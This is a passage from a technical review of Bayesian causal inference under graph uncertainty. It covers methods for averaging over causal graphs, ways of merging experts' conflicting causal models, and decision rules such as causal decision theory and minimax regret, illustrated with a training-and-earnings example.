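Linear effects are a strong assumption. Giudice, Kuipers and Moffa (2024), in *Bayesian Causal Inference with Gaussian Process Networks*, replace them with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth functions. Each variable is an unknown function of its parents, plus noise. The marginal likelihood no longer has a closed form, so they sample graphs from an approximation to the posterior that is easier to compute, then weight the sampled graphs to correct for the approximation. To predict an intervention, they set X and simulate its consequences through each sampled graph, one variable at a time.

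In a test on 50 simulated observations of five variables, the uncertainty grew considerably when the method was not given the true graph, and the true effects stayed roughly within the 80% intervals. In a four-variable example with 100 observations, where the exact distribution could be computed by listing every graph, the estimated distribution moved closer to it as the method drew more samples.

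A shortcut was about 3.5 times as fast. Like IDA, it fits a single regression of Y on X and the parents of X in each graph. Its estimates were often adequate, but sampling more graphs did not make them converge to the exact distribution, because a single simple regression could not capture effects that pass through several curved relationships.

Experiments make much larger systems feasible. Han, Vo and Brown (2025), in *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data*, studied 521 genes in cells where earlier researchers had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to perturb one gene at a time. Their method first estimates the total effect of each gene on every other, then looks for direct effects whose products along paths would add up to those totals, and reports a posterior probability for each arrow. These probabilities replicated well across subsets of the data and in a second,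 independent screen. This is good evidence that the results are reproducible, but it can't show that they are correct, because nobody knows the true graph.

### Networks trained to produce the average

Since 2025, researchers have trained neural networks to compute the averaged prediction directly from a dataset. One such network is MACE-TNP, which Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues present in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025). To make each training example, they draw a graph from the prior, draw the relationships between its variables, generate observational data, and simulate an intervention on the same system. They train the network to predict the result of the intervention from the observational data. Several graphs could have produced any given dataset, so the best possible prediction averages over them in proportion to their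 posterior probabilities. A network with unlimited capacity and training would therefore learn the exact Bayesian average without listing any graphs.

In a two-variable linear example where the exact average is known, the network's predictions approached that average as the sample grew. When the data could not identify the arrow's direction, the predictions still approached the average and correctly did not converge to the true interventional distribution. Adding five observations from an intervention brought them closer to that distribution.

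With three variables, the network also learned to adjust for a common cause but not for a mediator. When the researchers hid the common cause, more data did not eliminate the error.

The table compares the network with its strongest Bayesian rival and with a method that commits to a single graph. The score measures how little probability a method gave to what actually happened, so lower is better:

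| Simulated data | MACE-TNP | Best Bayesian rival | Single graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, smooth random curves | 564 | 629 | 749 |
| 3 variables, relationships from neural networks | 528 | 588 | 816 |
| 20 variables, mixed | 660 | 686 | 943 |
| 40 variables, mixed | 666 | 683 | 986 |

In three of the four rows, the single-graph method scored worse than every averaging method. In the second row, the averaging methods ranged from 528 to 851, and the worst of them did worse than the single graph. The network's lead depends on what it was trained on. A version trained only on neural-network relationships scored 678 on the smooth curves, worse than all four Bayesian rivals. Training on both kinds of relationship lowered its score to 584. On real measurements of 11 proteins, MACE-TNP and its best rival were practically tied.

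The training examples act as the prior, so an analyst who knows something about the graph would normally have to retrain the network to use that knowledge. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that can take this knowledge as input without retraining. For each ordered pair of variables, the user can enter that the first affects the second, that it does not, or that the relation is unknown. In a demonstration with two variables whose causal direction was unidentifiable, the network first gave an even mixture of the predictions for the two directions. With the direction entered, it gave the correct prediction for that graph alone.

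The same information would help in the running example. If the analysts learn that earnings came last, they can rule out the reverse chain. The chain's probability then rises from 0.60 to 0.67, and the averaged effect to 0.20.

Reuter and colleagues distinguish networks like these from others, such as CausalPFN, that average only over weights because they assume a particular kind of graph. The two kinds can look alike to a user, but the second omits the between-graph part of the variance.

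### Are the probabilities accurate?

A method's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the arrows it gives a probability of 0.8 exist. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) checks this on 12 simulated graphs with 25 variables. Of the arrows with a probability below 0.2, only 1.8% existed. Those above 0.8 had an average probability of 0.99, but 93.6% existed, so about one in 16 did not exist, compared with the one in 100 predicted. Those between 0.2 and 0.4 had an average probability of 0.28, but 6.7% existed, though only a few dozen arrows fell in this range.

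When graphs are equivalent, scoring individual arrows can penalise a method for uncertainty that the data cannot resolve. *SVI-DAG* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between each arrow's predicted probability and its true value, which is 1 if the arrow exists and 0 if it does not. If the chain is true, a method with a uniform prior gives the arrow from training to skill a probability of one third and scores poorly, even though the data justify no higher probability. *SVI-DAG* therefore also compares equivalence classes, which avoids this penalty.

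Good probabilities for individual arrows also do not guarantee good probabilities for effects. In the example, the arrow from training to skill has a probability of 0.6 and the arrow from earnings to skill has a probability of 0.1. Treating them as independent would give the collider a probability of 0.06, although the data have ruled it out. Giudice and colleagues note that one well-known method makes this independence assumption.

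*Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) tests effects directly, by estimating the probability that an effect exceeds a threshold in ten systems of four variables. Most of the methods agreed closely with a full enumeration of the graphs, but DiBS, a sampler that represents graphs by continuous numbers, overestimated these probabilities by orders of magnitude. Even with only four variables, it could badly mislead an analyst worried about a rare but harmful effect.

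### When the true graph is missing from the list

Posterior probabilities add up to 1 over the graphs the analyst considered, whether or not the true graph is among them. Suppose that training has no effect on skill and that unmeasured motivation affects both training and skill. With suitable weights, this graph fits the correlations in the running example perfectly. The true effect of training on earnings would then be zero, but the average would still be 0.18. If the analyst ruled out the chain, its 0.60 probability would be divided among the other graphs considered, which are also wrong.

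Ghosh and colleagues study what happens when a hidden common cause links two variables that have no arrow between them, but the analyst considers only graphs without hidden variables. The posterior starts to favour a false arrow once the correlation between the two variables, given the parents of one of them, exceeds about √(log N / N), where N is the sample size. The threshold is about 0.21 for 100 observations, 0.04 for 5,000 and 0.004 for a million. More data therefore make the error more likely, because weaker hidden causes are enough to produce it.

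How visible the error is depends on the colliders around the two variables. If the false arrow destroys a collider, many graphs become equivalent and the true arrows lose probability, which at least warns the analyst. If it preserves or creates colliders, the posterior stays concentrated on a few graphs that all contain the false arrow. Ghosh and colleagues call these noisy and silent failures. They calculated exact posteriors for five variables and 5,000 observations, with and without a hidden common cause:

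| Colliders near the hidden cause | True arrows, without → with | False arrow, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and preserved or increased (silent) | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.02 → 0.83 |
| Present, but reduced (noisy) | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.08 → 0.61 |
| Absent, but created (silent) | 0.54 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.89 |
| Absent throughout (noisy) | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.03 → 0.69 |

The third row is the most worrying because the hidden cause made the posterior more confident about the true arrows as well as the false one, so an analyst would have had less reason to suspect a problem. Better sampling would not have helped, since these calculations already included every graph without hidden variables. The experiments cover only linear models with one hidden cause, but they show that a confident posterior is not evidence that the list of graphs is complete.

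### Bootstrap frequencies are not probabilities of graphs

Analysts who would rather not choose priors may resample their data many times, learn a graph from each resample, and count how often an arrow appears. This bootstrap frequency estimates how often the same algorithm would find the arrow in new samples of the same size. An arrow that appears in 90% of the resamples is therefore not necessarily 90% probable. *Bayesian causal discovery* (2025) lists the bootstrap, confidence intervals and Bayesian posteriors as separate ways to measure uncertainty.

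An algorithm can repeatedly find the same wrong arrow. Suppose a program must return a single graph and breaks ties between equivalent graphs by the order of the columns in the spreadsheet. With a large sample from the running example, it could return the chain in 100% of resamples, but moving the training column to the end might make it return the fork in all of them instead. In the third region, where a harmful direct effect nearly cancels the benefit of skill, PC would return the same wrong collider from about nine in ten surveys of 1,000 workers.

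The analysts cannot use the 95% confidence set of causal orders that Ni describes in place of the posterior probabilities in step 4. The 95% guarantee means that the procedure would include a given correct order in at least 95% of large samples, not that any order in the set has a 95% probability of being correct.

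## Merging two causal models into one

After averaging, the economist and her colleague still have several graphs, each with a probability. A ministry that consults them might prefer one graph with one set of weights, which it could publish and use to predict the effects of any intervention. A group can often build such a model if its members' models differ only in detail, but every known way of merging models that contradict each other has a serious drawback.

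### Pooling the probabilities

The simplest approach is to ignore the graphs and average the experts' probabilities. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, cite a proof that, apart from trivial cases, weighted averaging is the only method that meets two modest conditions. The combined probability of an event must depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and it must be zero whenever every expert's probability is zero.

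But averaging can destroy causal information that everybody accepts. Suppose two experts on famine agree that drought and political conflict do not affect each other and are independent, but disagree about how likely they are:

| | Drought | Conflict | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| The other expert | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

If drought and conflict were independent, the probability of both would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In general, if the experts give drought the probabilities p₁ and p₂ and conflict q₁ and q₂, the average probability of both exceeds the product of the averages by (p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂)/4. Equal-weight averaging therefore preserves independence only if the experts agree on the probability of at least one of the two events.

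Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved in 1984 that many other rules also fail to preserve independence. One is geometric averaging, which multiplies the experts' probabilities for each combination of values, takes the root and rescales the results so they sum to 1. It would preserve independence in this example, but it generally fails to once the model includes famine and the experts disagree about how drought and conflict cause it.

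Genest and Wagner concluded that it is unreasonable to require a pooling rule to preserve independence. Bradley and colleagues disagree when the experts have a shared causal reason for it. Both sides have a point, because the pooled probabilities are reasonable as forecasts but not as predictions of interventions. News of a drought makes the more pessimistic expert more credible, so it should raise the probability of conflict from 50% to 82% (0.41/0.50). But if someone caused a drought, the probability of conflict should stay at 50%, since both experts deny that drought and conflict affect each other. Fitting a causal graph to the pooled probabilities would be a mistake, because the graph would need an arrow or a hidden common cause that neither expert believes in.

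In the running example, pooling loses the disagreement instead. The chain and the fork imply the same joint distribution, so averaging returns that distribution, which doesn't determine whether training affects skill.

### Voting on the arrows

Bradley and colleagues therefore propose settling the graph before the probabilities. An obvious way is to vote on each arrow, but a majority vote can produce a loop. Suppose three experts draw these graphs:

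- Expert 1: crop yields → famine → conflict
- Expert 2: famine → conflict → crop yields
- Expert 3: conflict → crop yields → famine

Two of the three experts accept that crop yields affect famine, two accept that famine affects conflict, and two accept that conflict affects crop yields. A graph built from these majority views contains a loop, although no expert's graph does.

Other rules run into similar trouble. Bradley and colleagues prove that with three or more variables, no rule for combining graphs meets all of these conditions:

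- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any set of acyclic graphs.
- **Acyclicity:** the group's graph never contains a loop.
- **Unbiasedness:** the group's verdict on an arrow depends only on the members' views about that arrow (independence), and the rule treats accepting and rejecting it alike (neutrality).
- **Non-dictatorship:** the group does not always adopt the same member's graph.

A group can escape the result by giving up any one of them.

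Giving up universal domain means using a rule that works only for groups whose members already agree to some extent. If they agree on the order in which events happen, and that causes come before effects, no vote can produce a loop. Majority voting also works if the members can line up so that, for every arrow, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents are on the other. The majority then adopts the graph of the person in the middle. In the running example, agreement on whether training or skill came first would settle the dispute without a vote.

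Giving up acyclicity would allow the group to accept the loop, but it could no longer predict interventions with the truncated factorisation.

The group can give up neutrality by requiring more than a simple majority for each arrow. With *m* variables, loops are impossible if every accepted arrow has the support of more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the members. Each member's graph omits at least one arrow of any loop, so the average support across a loop of *L* arrows is at most (*L* − 1)/*L*. Since *L* cannot exceed *m*, at least one of those arrows has too little support to be accepted. The threshold is two thirds for three variables and 90% for ten.

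Such a high threshold may leave few arrows in the merged model. This is risky because missing arrows did more damage than extra ones in Garant and Jensen's software experiments. Bradley and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a rule that avoids loops without rejecting too many arrows.

Recent software most often gives up the independence condition. A group can consider the arrows in a fixed order and reject any that would complete a loop. The order can then decide the result, so whoever sets the order can manipulate it. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) describes a program that first settles which variables are connected, then the colliders, and then any remaining directions. *Efficient Causal Structure Learning via Modular Subgraph Integration* (2026) uses weighted votes and then removes any loops. A group can also choose the acyclic graph with the smallest total difference from the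 members' graphs. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) has the similar goal of finding the graph that best fits many experts' answers about pairs of variables.

There is also a good argument against independence. Suppose three analysts agree that training raises earnings, but one thinks it works through skill, another through certificates and another through personal contacts. Each arrow gets only one vote, so majority voting would drop them all and leave a merged model in which training has no effect on earnings.

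The last option is to let one person decide, which wastes what the others know. Bradley and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which a trusted expert draws the graph and everyone contributes to the probabilities.

With only two analysts, voting achieves very little. Unanimity is the only threshold that rules out loops, and the chain and the fork share only the arrow from skill to earnings. A graph with that arrow alone preserves the analysts' shared expectation that skill raises earnings by 0.60. But it leaves training unconnected to skill, although both analysts accept a correlation of 0.5 between them. It also implies that training does nothing for earnings, which is the colleague's view on the question in dispute, even though the procedure is supposed to be neutral. Accepting every arrow that either analyst draws would create a loop between training and skill. Choosing the graph with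 the fewest differences from the analysts' two graphs gives a three-way tie between the chain, the fork and the graph with one arrow.

### Pooling the weights once the graph is settled

Once a group has a graph, Bradley and colleagues pool the members' probabilities for each variable given its parents, then multiply the results. In the famine example, the graph has no arrow between drought and conflict, so drought and conflict remain independent, and the group gives a probability of 0.25 to both occurring.

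This approach also lets the group trust different experts on different variables, such as a climatologist on rainfall and a political scientist on conflict. It often requires fewer probabilities too. For four binary variables, an expert must state 15 probabilities to describe the joint distribution directly, but only 9 with Bradley and colleagues' example graph.

It is hard to know what to ask a member who rejects the graph. Suppose the ministry adopts the chain and asks the colleague for the weight of training on skill. She would answer 0.5 if asked how much more skilled she would expect a worker with one more unit of training to be, but zero if asked how much more skilled the training would make that worker. Averaging the first answer with the economist's 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5 and a predicted effect on earnings of 0.30, while averaging the second gives a weight of 0.25 and an effect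 of 0.15. The ministry could instead ask her to suppose that the chain is correct, but Bradley and colleagues say it is unclear how to derive such an answer from a member's own model.

Analysts who agree on the graph must still decide whether to average their weights or their predictions. In an earlier example, the economist's weights were 0.5 and 0.6 and the colleague's were 0.3 and 0.4, so they predicted effects of 0.30 and 0.12. Their predictions average 0.21, but their weights average 0.4 and 0.5, which imply an effect of 0.20. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give a similar example in which experts estimate productivity, employment and GDP. They prove that when three or more quantities constrain one another, no rule can satisfy six conditions that include consistency and judging each quantity separately. Pooling only the weights and calculating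 the effect from them at least keeps the model consistent.

Dietrich and List also warn that averaging rewards exaggeration, since a group member who thinks the average is too low can raise it by overstating their own estimate. The median is less vulnerable to this, but with only two analysts there is no middle estimate.

### Merging compatible models

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, begin by asking which experts' models a policymaker can merge without overruling any of the experts. They consider cases where the experts' original data are unavailable and their models may contain different variables. The models' equations have no random errors, although outside influences can affect the variables.

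Their test goes through the shared variables one at a time. One model dominates another with respect to a variable if it gives the same account of that variable's causes, possibly in more detail. This requires two things:

- The variable's parents in the less detailed model are its nearest shared ancestors in the more detailed one.
- Setting the other shared variables to any values gives the variable the same value in both models, with influences that appear in only one model held at default values.

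Two models are compatible if, for each shared variable, one model dominates the other. The dominant model can differ between variables. The merged model takes each variable's equation from the model that dominates for that variable, or from the only model that contains it.

Suppose the economist draws training → skill → earnings with weights of 0.5 and 0.6, and the colleague draws training → earnings. If we ignore the error terms, their models are compatible when the colleague's weight is 0.30, the product of the economist's weights, and the merged model is the economist's chain. The models are incompatible if the colleague's weight is 0.20.

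Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model has no loops and preserves every conclusion of the original models about their own variables. It can also predict the effects of interventions that neither expert could analyse alone. Criminologists had already informally merged two models of domestic violence, one covering what leads to an arrest and the other covering how an arrest affects later violence.

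Alrajeh and colleagues argue that their rule meets all of Bradley and colleagues' conditions except neutrality, which they consider unreasonable. This claim is generous, because one of the other conditions, universal domain, requires a merged model for any set of graphs, and the rule gives none when the experts' models are incompatible. Two models with exactly the same variables are compatible only if they are identical, so the method cannot merge the chain with the fork, although it can merge a detailed model with a simpler one.

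Some models are only partly compatible. In one example, two experts explain how prisoners become radicalised, one in Pennsylvania and the other in Texas. Each lists three causes of order in the prison, and the lists don't overlap. A merged model can include all six causes, but it leaves some of their combined effects undefined. Alrajeh and colleagues also show how to split models into parts, so that a policymaker can merge the compatible parts and isolate the rest.

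### Weighting incompatible experts

When experts are incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues give the policymaker a probability distribution over models. The policymaker states how confident she is in each expert and treats their chances of being right as independent. For every set of compatible experts, she calculates the probability that exactly those experts are right, then rescales these probabilities so they add up to 1.

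They illustrate this with three experts on famine. Expert 1 thinks that conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields. Expert 2 thinks that it causes famine directly and does not affect crop yields. Expert 3 agrees with Expert 2 and adds that government corruption causes conflict. Experts 2 and 3 are compatible with each other, but neither is compatible with Expert 1. If the policymaker's confidence in the three is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the probabilities are:

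| Who is right | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Only Expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only Expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only Expert 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

Merging the models of Experts 2 and 3 gives Expert 3's model, so that model has a total probability of 0.54. This is also the probability that corruption contributes to famine.

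The independence assumption is doubtful even in this example. Expert 3's model contains everything in Expert 2's, so Expert 3 can hardly be right if Expert 2 is wrong. The rescaling also discards the 12% chance that all three are wrong.

When two analysts' models are incompatible, the method compares the odds that each analyst is right. If the ministry's confidence is 0.6 in the economist and 0.5 in her colleague, it still has two models, the economist's chain with a probability of 0.6 and her colleague's fork with a probability of 0.4.

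### Experts with different focus areas

A missing arrow can mean that an expert looked for an effect and found none, or that they never considered it. Friedenberg and Halpern (2020), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, therefore ask each expert to list the possible causes they considered for each variable. Friedenberg and Halpern prefer one expert's account of a variable to another's if the first expert considered everything the second did and can explain the second's results.

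Suppose two chemists study a reaction between two ingredients. One thinks that it occurs whenever the amounts add up to at least 5. The other, who specialises in the reaction, has found that the threshold is 9 in freezing conditions, 5 in cool ones and 4 in hot ones. The specialist can explain the first chemist's rule, because it is correct in cool conditions. But the first chemist knows that freezing temperatures increase the supply of one ingredient, which the specialist never considered. The merged model includes the effects of temperature on both the threshold and the supply. Under Alrajeh and colleagues' rule, the two models would be incompatible.

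But the extension can produce loops. If the economist never considered whether skill affects training, and the colleague never considered whether training affects skill, the rule would accept both arrows. Friedenberg and Halpern give a similar example with four variables, and they also give a quick check that can rule out loops.

They also suggest giving less weight to a merged model if one expert can explain the other's results only by assuming many different background conditions. How much less is a matter of judgment. In one of their examples, a merged model ties for first among five candidates under one formula and comes fourth under another.

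### One graph or a mixture

Merging two causal graphs into one may not be necessary, because their predictions can be averaged instead. Suppose that training and skill have a correlation of 0.5, and that the arrow between them is equally likely to point either way. Each graph predicts that raising the cause by one standard deviation raises the effect by 0.5 standard deviations, and that changing the effect does nothing to the cause. The average prediction is therefore that raising either variable by one standard deviation raises the other by 0.25. No acyclic graph over these two variables has an effect in both directions, so none can reproduce the averaged predictions.

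A model with a feedback loop could match both averages, but it would imply that both interventions work. In the mixture, exactly one works, and its effect is 0.5. If an experiment showed that training raises skill by 0.5, the analysts would conclude that raising skill does not increase training, but someone who believed in the feedback loop would have no reason to conclude this.

One practical reason to merge models is that a single graph is easier to explain and check than a list of weighted alternatives. With Alrajeh and colleagues' method, the number of models can grow exponentially with the number of experts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation*, also give a statistical reason, which is that small changes in the data can change which graph looks best. They merge graphs from several algorithms, weight each graph by how well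 it predicts data not used to fit it, and prove that the merged model predicts almost as well as the best candidate.

Their simulations provide only weak evidence that merging improves on choosing one graph. They combined nine algorithms on three types of graph with 100 variables. For two types, the merged graph was about as accurate as the best algorithm's, but that algorithm had received at least 97% of the weight, so the others had little influence on the result. For the third type, three algorithms shared the weight, and the merged graph had an average of about 2.3 wrong connections, compared with 0.2 for the best algorithm alone.

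Weighting graphs by their predictions also cannot choose between graphs that predict equally well. If the chain and the fork have equal weights, neither direction of the arrow between training and skill passes the two-thirds threshold. Wu and colleagues sensibly suggest keeping the connection but leaving its direction open. The result, training − skill → earnings, accurately describes what the analysts agree on but does not predict what training would do to earnings.

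A mixture does make that prediction, and it keeps the reasons for each possible answer. Its main drawbacks are that somebody has to supply the probabilities and that its average may be a number nobody believes, like the 0.18 in the earlier example. The ministry doesn't have to rely on that average, because it can choose a policy without merging the models.

In a looser sense, a mixture can be a single model. Alrajeh and colleagues mention a definition of acyclic models that allows the arrows to differ between contexts, as long as no context contains a loop. If the context includes which analyst is right, one model can contain both the chain and the fork. Dietrich and List similarly suggest treating a disputed rule as one more variable to judge. This makes the notation tidier, but the ministry still needs a probability for each analyst.

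For most groups, it makes sense to merge the compatible parts and keep a mixture for the rest. The ministry could publish one account of how skill affects earnings, with the weight of 0.6 that both analysts accept, and two alternative accounts of how training and skill are related.

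## Deciding and choosing experiments while the disagreement lasts

The ministry may have to decide whether to fund the training scheme before anyone knows which graph is right. Three analysts advise it. The economist accepts the chain, and her colleague accepts the fork. The third analyst also accepts the chain but expects skill to raise earnings by 0.4, not 0.6, in the region where the scheme will run.

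Suppose that raising a worker's training by one standard deviation costs as much as 0.12 standard deviations of earnings. The scheme is then worth funding if its effect exceeds 0.12. The table gives the net gain per worker at this cost and at a cost of 0.25:

| Analyst | Predicted effect | Net gain at a cost of 0.12 | Net gain at a cost of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist (chain, weight 0.6) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
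| Third analyst (chain, weight 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| Colleague (fork) | 0 | −0.12 | −0.25 |

At a cost of 0.12, the economist and the third analyst both recommend the scheme, so they can leave the weight unsettled. Only the dispute about structure affects the decision at that cost. At 0.25, the dispute about the weight affects it too.

If the ministry accepts the weight of 0.6 and gives the chain a probability of *p*, the expected effect is 0.30*p*. It should fund the scheme at a cost of 0.12 if *p* exceeds 0.4, and at a cost of 0.25 if *p* exceeds 0.83. With the third analyst's weight, the expected effect is 0.20*p*, and the threshold at a cost of 0.12 rises to 0.6. If *p* is 0.5, the decision therefore depends on the weight even at the lower cost, where the weight would not matter if the chain were certain.

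With a probability of 0.6 for the chain, the averaged effect was 0.18, a number that no graph implies. The average is still enough for this decision, because the net gain is the effect minus a fixed cost, so its expected value depends only on the expected effect. The average would not be enough if the payoff had a threshold, for example if the finance minister would renew the scheme only if the true effect was at least 0.25. The average is below 0.25, but the true effect has about a 50% chance of reaching it. This is the 60% chance that the chain is right, multiplied by the 84% chance that the effect in the chain is large enough, given the earlier standard deviation of 0.05.

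### Weighing acts over dependency hypotheses

Weighting each model's prediction by its probability is an application of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they bring about. The version in David Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981) suits this dispute well. Lewis uses dependency hypotheses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as maximally specific propositions about how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on the agent's present acts. If K stands for a dependency hypothesis, the expected utility of an act A is:

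EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

A dependency hypothesis is maximally specific, so it includes the weights as well as the arrows. The economist, her colleague and the third analyst therefore hold three different dependency hypotheses, and the formula covers both disputes in a single sum. If the ministry gives the chain a probability of 0.6 and considers the two weights equally likely, the three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The expected effect is 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15, so the scheme is worth funding at a cost of 0.12 but not at 0.25.

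The philosopher Brian Skyrms published a similar theory in 1980. He separates the factors that an act cannot influence (K) from those that it may influence (C):

EU(A) = Σ P(K) Σ P(C | K and A) × U(C and K and A)

In the chain, skill belongs in C because training can change it, whereas in the fork it belongs in K. In the fork, holding K fixed removes the association between training and earnings, just as adjusting for skill does.

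Both formulas use the probability of K, not its probability given the act, so choosing an act does not count as evidence about the world, as it does in evidential decision theory. In the running example, people with one standard deviation more training than average have expected earnings of 0.30 under the chain, the fork and the reverse chain. A worker who judged by that figure would pay 0.12 for the course even if certain of the fork, in which having training is only a sign of skill. Fisher's theory of smoking has the same structure. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, giving up cigarettes would be evidence that a person lacked the gene but would not lower their risk of cancer.

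The best-known objection to causal decision theory is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since your choice cannot change what is already in them, yet people who take only the closed box end up richer. Defenders answer that the problem rewards irrationality. The ministry doesn't need to settle this debate, because nobody has set the workers' skills by predicting its policy.

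### Deciding without probabilities

The analysts may be unwilling to state probabilities or may state very different ones. In the earlier example, the economist gave the chain a probability of 0.9 and her colleague gave it 0.2, which puts them on opposite sides of the 0.4 threshold. Some decision rules need only the set of possible effects, which here are 0 and 0.30.

One such rule is to choose the act with the best worst case. If the scheme costs 0.12 per worker, funding it could lose that whole amount, while doing nothing loses nothing, so the ministry does nothing. This rule is very conservative because it rejects any scheme that costs anything if even one candidate graph gives the scheme no effect. Without further assumptions, jointly normal data always fit at least one such graph.

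Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the payoff from the best act in hindsight minus the payoff from the act chosen. The ministry's regret is 0.12 if it funds the scheme and the fork is true, and 0.18 if it does nothing and the chain is true, so under this rule it funds the scheme.

The ministry can reduce the largest regret further by training only some of the workers. If it trains a share *s*, its regret is 0.18(1 − *s*) under the chain and 0.12*s* under the fork. These are equal when *s* is 60%, where the regret is 0.072.

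Minimising regret also has a drawback, because a single implausible graph can reverse the choice. Suppose a new graph is added in which training lowers earnings by 0.13. The largest regret from training everyone rises to 0.13 + 0.12 = 0.25, which exceeds the 0.18 from doing nothing. If the ministry can only train everyone or no one, minimising the largest regret now means cancelling the scheme, even if nobody gives the new graph more than a 1% chance. Decisions made by rules that ignore probabilities therefore depend heavily on which graphs are included.

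### What a better model is worth

The ministry could also pay to find out which graph is right, and with probabilities it can calculate how much that is worth. If the chain has probability *p* = 0.6, funding the scheme at a cost of 0.12 has an expected net gain of 0.06. A ministry that knew which graph was right would fund the scheme only if it was the chain, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108. Finding out is therefore worth 0.048 per worker. It would be worth most, 0.072, if *p* were 0.4, and nothing if *p* were 0 or 1.

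People who suspect that their model is wrong often have no probabilities for the alternatives. Eilat and Eliaz (2025), in *Rational Misspecification*, propose an upper limit on what such people would pay for a better model. The limit is the largest regret they could have from sticking with their planned act under any model consistent with what they already know. If a better model costs more than this, Eilat and Eliaz call them rationally misspecified. A ministry that plans to fund the scheme would pay at most 0.12 per worker to learn whether the chain or the fork is right, and one that plans to do nothing would pay at most 0.18.

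The consistency requirement limits the regret, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose an analyst knows that training and skill correlate at 0.5 and that skill and earnings correlate at 0.6, but has never seen training and earnings in the same dataset. The missing correlation could be anything from −0.39 to 0.99. If a lottery had assigned the training, this correlation would be the training's effect on earnings. An analyst who trusted the chain from training through skill to earnings, and planned to fund the scheme, could regret it by as much as 0.39 + 0.12 = 0.51, so learning the missing correlation could be worth a great deal.

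Eilat and Eliaz apply their method to the Dieter's Dilemma, in which people take a supplement because they mistake a symptom of ill health for a cause. In the population they imagine, two thirds of people take the supplement if it costs 0.30 and a healthy day is worth 1. Everyone has the same wrong causal graph and could pay to learn how health really depends on the supplement.

For people who take the supplement, the worst case is the actual one, in which the supplement does nothing and they would save 0.30 by stopping. For people who don't take it, the worst case consistent with the frequencies they know is that 75% of those who take it are healthy and nobody else is. They would then gain 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45 by starting, so they would give up as much as 0.45 to learn the truth, even though it would only confirm that they are right not to take the supplement.

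If consultants who know the truth can serve fewer than a third of the population, they will sell only to people who don't take the supplement, and nobody's behaviour will change. Eilat and Eliaz find the same result for any cost between 0.25 and 0.375. However, the result depends on the assumption that people would pay the upper limit. People who think the 75% scenario is unlikely would pay much less than 0.45, and the information might then reach those who need it.

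### Averaging compared with picking the likeliest graph

Many analysts pick the most likely graph and choose the best act for it, instead of weighing all the graphs. Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, compares this approach with minimising the average loss over both graphs when the only candidates are X → Y and Y → X. According to Kaptein, averaging helps most when uncertainty about the graph is substantial, the best acts under the two graphs differ substantially, and the loss is sensitive to the act.

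Kaptein also proves that averaging is optimal if the analyst's prior probabilities match the process that generates the graphs and weights. This follows almost directly from the definition of averaging, which is choosing the act with the lowest expected loss. It is harder to determine how much averaging reduces that loss.

The scheme's cost determines when picking the likeliest graph and averaging over the graphs lead the ministry to different decisions. Picking the likeliest graph means funding the scheme if the chain's probability exceeds 0.5, while averaging means funding it if the probability exceeds the cost divided by 0.30. At a cost of 0.12, the two approaches differ only when the probability is between 0.4 and 0.5. At a cost of 0.25, they differ when it is between 0.5 and 0.83. For example, if the probability is 0.6, a ministry that picks the chain funds a scheme with an expected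 loss of 0.07 per worker. At a cost of 0.15, both thresholds are 0.5, so the approaches always agree.

This conflicts with a lower bound that Kaptein gives for the expected gain from averaging:

gain ≥ κ × Δ × (probability of the less likely graph) × (probability of picking the wrong graph)

Δ is the distance between the best acts under the two graphs. κ is a sensitivity constant such that any two acts a distance δ apart differ in loss by at least κδ.

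A simple case shows that the bound is wrong. Let the act *a* be any number from 0 to 1, with a loss of −0.8*a* under one graph and 0.2*a* under the other. The graphs have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who picks the likelier graph chooses *a* = 1. The average loss is 0.6 × (−0.8*a*) + 0.4 × 0.2*a* = −0.4*a*, so someone who averages also chooses *a* = 1 and gains nothing by averaging. But κ is 0.2, Δ is 1 and both probabilities in the bound are 0.4 if the graph probabilities are accurate, so the gain should be at least 0.032. These are the losses from a treatment with a burden of 0.2 and a benefit of either 1 or 0, and Kaptein says that the theory holds for losses of this kind. The three conditions are a useful checklist, but averaging gains nothing unless it changes the act.

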